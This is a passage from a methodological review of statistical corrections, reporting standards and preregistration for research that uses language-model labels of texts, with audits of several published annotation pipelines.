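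On 17 other datasets, they estimated prevalence from 100 human labels combined with labels from Flan-UL2, an older open model. For misinformation, the model was 77.6% accurate. The estimate from its labels alone was off by 9 points, and the 95% interval contained the true value in only 0.6% of trials. After correction, the interval contained the true value in 96.2% of trials, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. For toxicity, where the model was only 56.6% accurate, the correction removed an error of 35 points, but the corrected estimate was hardly more precise than the one from human labels alone (4.9 against 5.0 points).

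Confidence-driven inference uses the model's confidence to choose which texts people label. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) ask the model for a label and then, in a separate step, for the probability that the label is right. As human labels come in, a program estimates how often the model is wrong at each level of confidence. It then selects each text for human labelling with a probability proportional to the square root of the model's expected squared error on that text. For a yes/no label, a text with a 16% chance of being wrongly labelled by the model is four times as likely to go to a person as a text with a 1% chance. The correction formula adjusts for these unequal probabilities, and the method also tunes $\lambda$.

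Gligorić and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o's labels and 500 human labels. They compared it with the simple correction on a uniform random sample, and measured how much each method raised the effective sample size, which is the number of human labels that would give the same precision on their own. The last column shows how often the 90% interval from the model's labels alone contained the reference value.

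| Quantity | Confidence-driven | Simple correction | Model alone: interval correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | +30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and similar words on politeness | +319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between affirming words and a headline's stance on global warming | +103% | +14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | +30% | +21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | +64% | +61% | 90% |

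The two negative figures mean that the simple correction did worse than human labels alone. The global warming result shows that higher agreement with people does not guarantee a more accurate estimate. GPT-4o agreed with people more on that task (kappa 0.57) than on the other two, yet its uncorrected labels gave an effect in the wrong direction.

The comparison probably overstates the advantage over design-based supervised learning. Gligorić and colleagues equate their simple baseline with that method, but the baseline lacks the trained prediction model that would discount unreliable labels. Tuning $\lambda$ protects only against poor labels. If the confidence scores are misleading, people will label the wrong texts, and the estimate can be less precise than one from an ordinary random sample of human labels. A sample chosen by confidence also contains too many difficult texts, so anyone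 who uses it to report the model's accuracy has to weight each text by $1/\pi$.

### Do corrections beat human labels alone?

Researchers can always ignore the model's labels and analyse only the human-labelled sample. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues compared this option with prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025). They ran logistic regressions on four datasets, with labels from DeepSeek v3, Phi-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the encoder BERT.

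On average, both corrections came closer to the result from labelling everything by hand than the human sample alone did. Design-based supervised learning usually did best, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than both alternatives at every sample size, and Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues couldn't explain why. With fewer than 200 human labels, the corrections became unstable. The 100 labels that Egami and colleagues used were enough to estimate a single prevalence, but a regression with four explanatory variables requires estimating more quantities from the same sample.

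Baumann and colleagues are more sceptical. They tested 21 remedies against wrong conclusions on their 37 annotation tasks. The remedies combined three ways of choosing texts for people to label (at random, lowest model confidence first, or by predicted error) with three ways of using the human labels (alone, as replacements for the model's labels on the same texts, or to correct estimates based on the model's labels). The remedies that used model labels took them from a randomly chosen model, GPT-4o, or the model that did best on the human sample.

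Replacing some model labels with human ones left false-positive rates at 30% to 38%, which fits the small effect of replacement in the worked example. Confidence-driven inference reduced the rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also lowered it substantially. But these corrections missed real effects more often than simple replacement did, by up to 60 percentage points.

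In the two-party example, with 2,000 speeches per party, the uncorrected estimate was centred on a difference of 4 points, with a margin of 2.6 points, although the true difference was zero. If people label 250 speeches from each party, the simple correction centres the estimate on zero, but the margin widens to 5.6 points. If one party really did have 4 points more populist speeches, the corrected analysis would detect this only about 30% of the time. Part of this apparent loss of power arises because the uncorrected margin was narrower than was justified.

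More surprisingly, Baumann and colleagues found that a random sample of 100 human labels, used alone, produced about 10% false positives, far fewer than model labels with or without replacements. Using 1,000 human labels and no model labels gave the lowest overall risk of a wrong conclusion, about 20%, compared with 31% to 50% for uncorrected model labels. It also gave the best trade-off between false positives and missed effects at every significance threshold they tried. They conclude that even 100 human labels control false positives better than sophisticated corrections. Their figures support this for some corrections but not for confidence-driven inference, which produced fewer false positives at the same sample size.

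The test also favours human labels in a way that wouldn't apply to large projects. Most of the datasets have fewer than 10,000 texts, and Baumann and colleagues allowed the human sample to cover up to 70% of a dataset. When people have labelled more than half of the texts, the model's labels add little information. A more accurate model would also have made the corrections more precise. A correction is the better choice for a collection of 100,000 texts and a model that makes few errors, according to the calculation in the worked example.

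Baumann and colleagues found that the way of choosing texts made little difference, although Gligorić and colleagues had reported large gains from it. One reason may be that stated confidence was a rather poor guide to accuracy across the wider range of tasks and models that Baumann and colleagues tested.

Both estimates use the same human labels, so a researcher can calculate both without further labelling. The plan should name the main one in advance. For a regression with fewer than 200 human labels, using the human sample alone as the main analysis is safer for avoiding false positives. If that sample is too small to detect an effect of plausible size, the researcher can label more texts by hand or find a more accurate model.

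### When the human labels contain errors

In many projects, two coders label the sample and an expert decides only some of the cases. For such data, Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, apply the correction twice. They first use the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels in the sample, then use the corrected sample to correct the model's labels in the full collection. If the coders label 10% of the texts and an expert reviews a quarter of those, each expert decision represents 40 texts. The correction still works if the coders' labels are biased or both coders make the same errors, as long as the expert's decisions are right.

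When the coders' labels contained useful information, this method had 10% to 17% less error than using only the expert's decisions, in simulations and in a test on Wikipedia discussion comments. The 95% intervals remained valid.

The method requires many teams to change how they use expert review. They send a text to the expert only if the two coders disagree, so the expert never sees texts on which they agree, and any mistake that both coders make stays in the estimate. Chew and Williams allow teams to send the expert mostly disagreements, provided they also send a random share of the agreed texts. The method then estimates what the expert would have decided for every text, which is the right target only if the expert measures the intended concept.

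### Texts with no single right label

All of these corrections assume that each text has one right label. But for some texts the codebook allows two defensible readings, and an expert who labels one of these texts has to choose between them. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting the range of results that the defensible readings allow, which they call ambiguity-aware bounds.

Bounds on a prevalence are calculated in the same way as for missing labels. If 20% of texts are clearly positive, 72% clearly negative and 8% ambiguous, the bounds are 20% and 28%, each with its own sampling error.

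People can't read 10,000 texts to find the ambiguous ones, so Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement between models as a stand-in and correct it with a random sample. The formula is the same as before, with ambiguity in place of the label:

$$\tilde A = \hat A + \frac{S}{\Pr(S=1)}\,(A-\hat A).$$

$\hat A$ is the guess, based on the models' disagreement, about whether a text is ambiguous, $A$ is a human reader's judgement, and $S$ marks the texts in the sample. Suppose the models disagree on 12% of the collection. In a random sample of 500 texts, people find that 30 (6%) are clear although the models disagree on them, and 10 (2%) are ambiguous although the models agree. The corrected share of ambiguous texts is 12% − 6% + 2% = 8%. The basic version assumes that the labels of the clear texts are right, but an extended version also corrects those, using the human labels for the sample.

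Comparisons between groups are more sensitive to how ambiguous texts are labelled. Suppose 24% of party A's speeches and 18% of party B's are clearly populist, and another 8% of each party's speeches are ambiguous. The difference is lowest if all of A's ambiguous speeches count as "no" and all of B's as "yes", which gives 24 − 26 = −2 points. It is highest in the opposite case, at 32 − 18 = 14 points. In a linear regression, each text has a known weight in the coefficient, so the software can find the lower bound by giving each ambiguous text the label that lowers the coefficient, and the upper bound by giving each the label that raises it.

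Nakamura and colleagues applied the method to the study of which countries describe climate change as a security threat at the United Nations. They read 200 of the 4,525 speech segments and judged 24 ambiguous. One, for example, contained the phrase "a grave threat to humankind's survival" but no suggestion of a role for the Security Council, which the study's definition also required. Seven open models labelled all the segments. The uncorrected regression and design-based supervised learning both gave much narrower intervals than the bounds did, but different defensible labels for the ambiguous segments could reverse the sign of the estimated coefficient.

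The bounds describe the worst case, which can be more pessimistic than the result under any usable codebook. In the two-party example, the lower bound is reached only if the same kind of speech counts as "no" for party A and "yes" for party B. A real rule, such as "a threat to survival is enough", would label similar speeches the same way for both parties. When researchers can write down the competing readings, they can have people label the sample under each one and report a corrected estimate for each. The bounds are more useful when the doubtful texts have little in common and no short list of rules would settle them. In that case, Nakamura and colleagues advise marking any doubtful text as ambiguous, because missing an ambiguous text can make the bounds too narrow, while marking one unnecessarily only makes them wider.

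## Reporting a pipeline and judging a published dataset

A reader can correct someone else's estimate only if the researcher has published the human labels and explained how they drew the sample. Most other checks also depend on what the researcher shares. A spreadsheet of final labels with one accuracy figure doesn't show how many answers the validator rejected, which category contains the errors, or how many configurations the researcher tried first.

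### What a reader needs

| What to report | What a reader can't judge without it |
|---|---|
| Codebook and full prompt, with examples and output instructions | Whether the model had the same rules as the human coders |
| Model snapshot or exact weights, and the dates of the calls | Which model produced the labels, and whether it could have changed partway |
| Settings, batch size and any shortening of long texts | Whether a rerun uses the same configuration |
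| Raw outputs from every attempt | Whether the program extracted the labels correctly |
| First-attempt validity rate for each label | Whether the validator rejected one label more often than another |
| Retries, default labels and texts left without a label | How far rejected answers could have moved the estimate |
| Every configuration tried, with its estimate | Whether the researcher could have picked the result |
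| Correct and wrong labels for each class and each group compared | Whether errors could explain the finding |

Most of this fits into one paragraph and an archive. For an invented study of populism, the paragraph could read:

> We labelled 10,000 speeches on 3–5 March 2026 with gpt-oss-120b at temperature 0, one speech per call. The validator accepted 94% of the first answers (82% of "yes" answers and 97% of "no" answers). After up to three retries, 30 speeches still had no label. We had run nine configurations (three models, three prompts) on a pilot sample, where the gap between the parties ranged from 2 to 5 points. We chose the configuration with the highest F1 on 200 development speeches. In a random test sample of 500 speeches, the model found 84 of the 100 populist speeches (41 of 50 for party A, 43 of 50 for party B) and wrongly labelled 16 of the 400 others as populist (9 of 200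 for party A, 7 of 200 for party B). The archive contains the codebook, prompts, weights, settings and all raw answers.

The nine configurations include those the researcher abandoned, and repeated runs count too. The software by Tichý and colleagues can compare models by their most accurate run, but they warn that this can overstate the expected performance of models run many times. A paper that reports its best run without giving the number of runs has the same problem.

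### Where published checklists differ

Törnberg's 2024 standards cover model choice, prompts, stability, validation, and ethical and legal questions. Later lists are more specific but differ on what is essential.

McLaren and colleagues set a minimum of seven items to report: the model's identity, its quantisation, the prompt, the sampling settings, the use of examples, the hardware, and the time and energy used. This list is useful for rerunning an open model but less useful for judging the labels, because it leaves out retries, dropped texts and results by class. It also allows a "representative template" in place of the full prompt, so readers might not see that a category rule is missing.

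*Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025), a study of whether models can check systematic reviews against a reporting standard, includes a completed checklist. The checklist covers the model's output before and after processing, the annotation guidelines, and the data used to develop the prompts. These items let a reader see whether post-processing changed the labels and whether the researchers tuned the prompt on their test data.

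The lists also differ on where the information belongs. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) separates requirements from recommendations and places some items, such as the purpose of using a model, in the paper itself. The GUIDE-LLM checklist for behavioural science, which *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reproduces, lets authors refer to an appendix. It also requires separate entries for models with different purposes, so a second model that reviews the first one's labels would need its own entry. Camuffo and colleagues intend their checklist for both preregistration and peer review, which would let a reviewer compare the plan with the finished paper.

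Checklists may not improve reporting much by themselves. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured how many relevant details computational linguists report about human annotation. Reporting improved from 2018 to 2021. When a major group of conferences introduced a checklist in 2022, reporting improved only modestly, and later progress was slower than before. The researchers caution that awareness may have risen earlier, because another conference had introduced a similar checklist in 2021. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* adds that peer reviewers rarely check whether authors filled in their checklists accurately. Raw outputs are more useful than a completed checklist because readers can test them.

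### What preregistration prevents

Preregistration means depositing a dated plan in a registry before seeing the results. For an annotation pipeline, the plan would fix the prompt, model, settings, validator and statistical analysis. A researcher who then finds no gap between two parties can't quietly switch to a prompt that produces one.

Preregistration works well if the texts don't exist yet, as with answers to a survey that hasn't started. When the texts and the model are already available, the registry can't show what the researcher did before filing the plan, so someone could run 50 configurations and then register the one with the most convenient results.

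Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose using a model that nobody has been able to try:

1. Develop the whole procedure on current models.
2. Register it, with rules precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a future model is eligible.
3. Run the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards, and report the result.

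Researchers who use their template also specify in the plan what makes an output invalid, how many times the pipeline may retry, what happens to texts that still fail, and how many failures would lead them to abandon the model and wait for the next one.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers. Models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as AI-written or not, when the true share of AI-written reviews was presumably zero. They also picked the lower-calorie day in 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days, which should be the second day about half the time. The researchers ran 11 configurations on 20 models. They counted a false finding if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews AI-written or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

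With the next model released, 17 of 23 false findings about reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 about diaries (73%) disappeared. In the preregistered part of the study, six of seven disappeared.

The 73% is easier to interpret alongside the full table of diary results, in which about a quarter of all configurations crossed the 53% line on any given model. Configurations that had crossed it on the previous model did so again 27% of the time, so searching for a convenient configuration on an old model gave almost no advantage on the new one. The protocol is meant to achieve this, but a researcher who had never searched would still have faced about a one in four risk of a false finding. For the reviews, searching kept some of its advantage, since 26% of earlier false findings recurred, compared with a general rate of about 12%.

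The 53% threshold is also low. Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional significance test would require 59%, and only two of the diary results reached that. The experiment is therefore better evidence about small shifts in labels than about results that a journal would accept as significant.

Preregistration removes the advantage of searching but does not correct the model's ordinary errors. If current and future models all mislabel angry language as populism, a registered analysis will show the same false gap between parties. The new model is also untested on the researcher's texts, so the plan should set a minimum performance for each class and require the model to meet it on the human-labelled test sample first.

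A researcher could also register many plans and publish only one. Some registries counter this by blocking near-duplicates or making every plan public after a set period. Waiting for an eligible model is a smaller problem, since the median wait in the study was about ten days. Limiting the plan to open-weight models would probably lengthen the wait, but other researchers could then rerun the analysis later.

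### A 75% accuracy threshold in practice

The pipeline in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* is useful to audit because the paper publishes its codebook, its prompts and the model's accuracy on each question. The main findings come from 284 papers that people read in full. For example, 29% of these papers report whether or how annotators were paid. A model then labelled a larger set of 1,891 papers, mainly to look for trends from 2023 to 2025.

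The researchers refined their prompts on 26 papers and tested them on a separate 125. They reported the model's answers only for the 13 of 31 questions on which its accuracy was above 0.75.

Separating the two sets was sound, but 125 papers are few for such a sharp cutoff. One question passed with 95 correct answers, or 76%, which gives a Wilson interval of about 68% to 83% for its true accuracy. A question with a true accuracy of 70% would pass about 12% of the time, with a measured accuracy at least 5 points too high. A question with a true accuracy of 80% would fail about 7% of the time. Using the same papers to select questions and to report their accuracy therefore makes the selected questions look somewhat more accurate than they are.

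The threshold also favours questions to which the answer is nearly always "no":

| Does the paper report this? | People answered "yes" | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of annotations | 6% | 90% | 94% | Yes |
| Ethics review | 11% | 88% | 89% | Yes |
| Restrictions on who could annotate | 14% | 83% | 86% | Yes |
| Payment | 29% | 78% | 71% | Yes |
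| Agreement between annotators | 46% | 78% | 54% | Yes |
| Steps to ensure quality | 22% | 58% | 78% | No |
| Task guidelines | 52% | 50% | 48% | No |

The "yes" shares come from all the papers that people read, so the fourth column is approximate for the 125 test papers. On the first three questions, always answering "no" would have done about as well as the model or better. The model scored 100% on a question about power analysis, a method for choosing the sample size, but none of the papers that people read had used the method, so always answering "no" would have done as well there too. The 78% for agreement between annotators is much better evidence that the model can find the information. Precision and recall for the "yes" answers would have shown this difference directly.

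The threshold may also have excluded questions that the model answered well, because errors in the human labels lower its measured accuracy. In training, the annotators matched the lead authors 81% of the time on yes/no questions. If the human labels are right that often, a model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would score 74.8% and narrowly miss the threshold.

One of the study's trends is based on the question with 95 correct answers, which was whether people and language models judged the same qualities of a system's output. According to the model's labels, they did in 4% of papers at the EMNLP conference in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. The study describes the practice as increasing, although the share fell by more than half from 2024 to 2025.

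People labelled no papers from EMNLP 2023 or 2025, so the model's accuracy is unknown for two of the three years. If the true share had been 40% in both 2024 and 2025, a fall in the model's hit rate from 75% to 30% would produce the observed 30% and 12%. That case is extreme, but a smaller change in the hit rate could explain part of the change in the observed share. If people read 50 random papers each from 2023 and 2025, that would be enough to distinguish 4% from 30%.

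The larger set also contains papers that don't belong in it, about 380 of the 1,891 at the rate people found in their sample (72 of 356).

Some details needed for a rerun are missing or unclear. The study doesn't report how often a failed type check led to a retry or how many answers were still missing afterwards, so a reader can't rule out that retries changed the mix of answers. The study also names the model as a dated version of GPT-4o-mini in one place and as GPT-4o in another.

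Publishing detailed results also helps readers find ordinary statistical mistakes. One table lists the share of papers that report payment as 29%, with a standard error of 0.0011. With 284 papers, the usual formula gives about 0.027, within the range of 0.01 to 0.03 stated elsewhere in the study. The researchers appear to have divided the correct figure by the square root of 500, the number of times they resampled the data.

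### Long papers and missing information

In a long paper, the only mention of payment may be a sentence in an appendix. Among the papers that people read for *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, 20% described their human evaluation only in the appendix. The pipeline gave the model only the abstract, the introduction and any sections that a keyword search flagged as relevant.

The prompt also told the model to answer "NA" or "No or N/A" when unsure, so the same answer could mean that the paper doesn't mention payment, that the question doesn't apply, that the model was uncertain, or that the keyword search missed the right section. Errors of the last two kinds make papers look less complete than they are, which favours the study's conclusion that authors leave out too much. If 30% of papers report payment and the search misses the relevant section in one in ten of those papers, even a perfect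 model would find only 27%.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues avoided the keyword problem by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the full text of each paper. The model extracted 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers and filled in a form with 26 categories for each task. Even with the full text, models commonly stop at the first relevant section and miss later tasks, so the researchers instructed Gemini to keep looking after it found one.

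Their test can't show how well the model labels the most complicated papers. They started with 61 papers but dropped 20 because people couldn't agree on the number of tasks or because a paper had too many tasks. The remaining 41 also differ in subject from the collection the model labelled. Open-ended text generation is a topic of 10% of the test papers and 44% of the collection.

Gemini matched the final human labels 79.9% of the time, while three open models matched them 63% to 67% of the time. The comparison is unequal because the open models received only selected sections of each paper, limited to 8,000 tokens, or the first 20,000 tokens if the program found no suitable section. Some of their errors may come from missing text. The researchers also used the same 41 papers to choose Gemini from six models and to validate it, so its score is probably a little too high.

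Gemini's 79.9% agreement with the final labels is slightly above the 79.2% agreement between two people, but the final labels came from discussion and were probably better than any one person's. Gemini agreed with individual people's labels 74.8% of the time, though its alpha was still marginally higher than the alpha between people (0.602 against 0.585). The model therefore seems roughly as consistent as one careful reader on the simpler papers.

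Agreement that information is absent can be almost meaningless. No test paper reported its annotators' political orientation, so perfect agreement on that category shows only that the model didn't invent one. The test doesn't measure whether the model would find this information in a paper that reports it.

A pipeline for long documents should use separate answers for "the paper says no", "the paper doesn't mention it" and "the model didn't receive the full text". A quotation can support a positive answer but can't show that something is absent, so people need to read some of the "not mentioned" papers in full.

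### A pipeline that removes doubtful dataset mentions

*AI for Monitoring and Classifying Data Used in Research Literature* (Macalaba and Solatorio, 2026) describes a World Bank pipeline that finds mentions of datasets in research papers. It looks for named datasets, such as the Demographic and Health Surveys, and for descriptions such as "household income survey data". Such a tool could show which surveys researchers use.

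Macalaba and Solatorio used language models to help make the training data for a smaller extraction model, which they trained on three sets of examples. For the first set, people marked dataset mentions in World Bank papers on refugees and migration. For the second, a language model wrote artificial examples for other subjects. For the third, a language model reviewed mentions that the pipeline had extracted and marked each one "keep" or "remove".

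The reviewer can remove an organisation that the pipeline mistook for a dataset, but its instructions forbid adding anything, so it can't add a survey that the pipeline missed. If it wrongly removes a real dataset, the extraction model may learn to ignore similar ones.

Macalaba and Solatorio credit a language model's review with filtering out false positives. The paper doesn't report how many mentions the reviewer removed, whether people checked those decisions, or how the extraction model performs without the review. Model reviewers can miss many errors and reject correct labels, so the benefit is unproven. The paper also doesn't make clear which model did the review; it mentions gpt-5-mini and unnamed open models for several stages of the work.

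Reported precision is excellent, at 0.99 to 1.00 on three collections. Recall ranges from 0.81 to 0.93, so the model misses 7% to 19% of mentions. The paper doesn't give the number of test mentions, so readers can't tell how uncertain these figures are. If 99 of 100 extracted mentions were correct, for example, the true precision could be as low as 95%. Two of the three test collections also served to monitor overfitting during training, so they weren't untouched test sets.

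The scoring rule is lenient. An extracted name counts as correct if more than half of the distinct words across it and the reference name appear in both. "Demographic and Health Survey" matches "Somalia Demographic and Health Survey" because they share four of five words. The rule is good enough for finding passages about surveys, but not for counting how often researchers use the Somali one.

The summary scores aren't comparable either. The figures for the older models fit a formula that gives precision more weight than recall, while those for the new model fit one that weights them equally. Here the inconsistency makes the new model look worse. Its passage-level score on the original test collection would be about 0.96 instead of 0.90 under the older models' formula.

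The results table combines all types of mention. A model that finds nearly every named survey but misses half the descriptive mentions could still have good overall recall, and a ranking based on its output would favour datasets with well-known names. The pipeline also classifies each dataset as a study's main source, supporting evidence or background, but the table does not report the accuracy of this classification separately. The paper refers readers to its online repository for further breakdowns.

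Someone who wants to use the counts could have people list every dataset in 100 randomly chosen papers and calculate recall separately for named and descriptive mentions. The people listing datasets should also read the tables, because Macalaba and Solatorio removed sections containing tables when preparing the papers, so a dataset named only in those sections would never reach the model.
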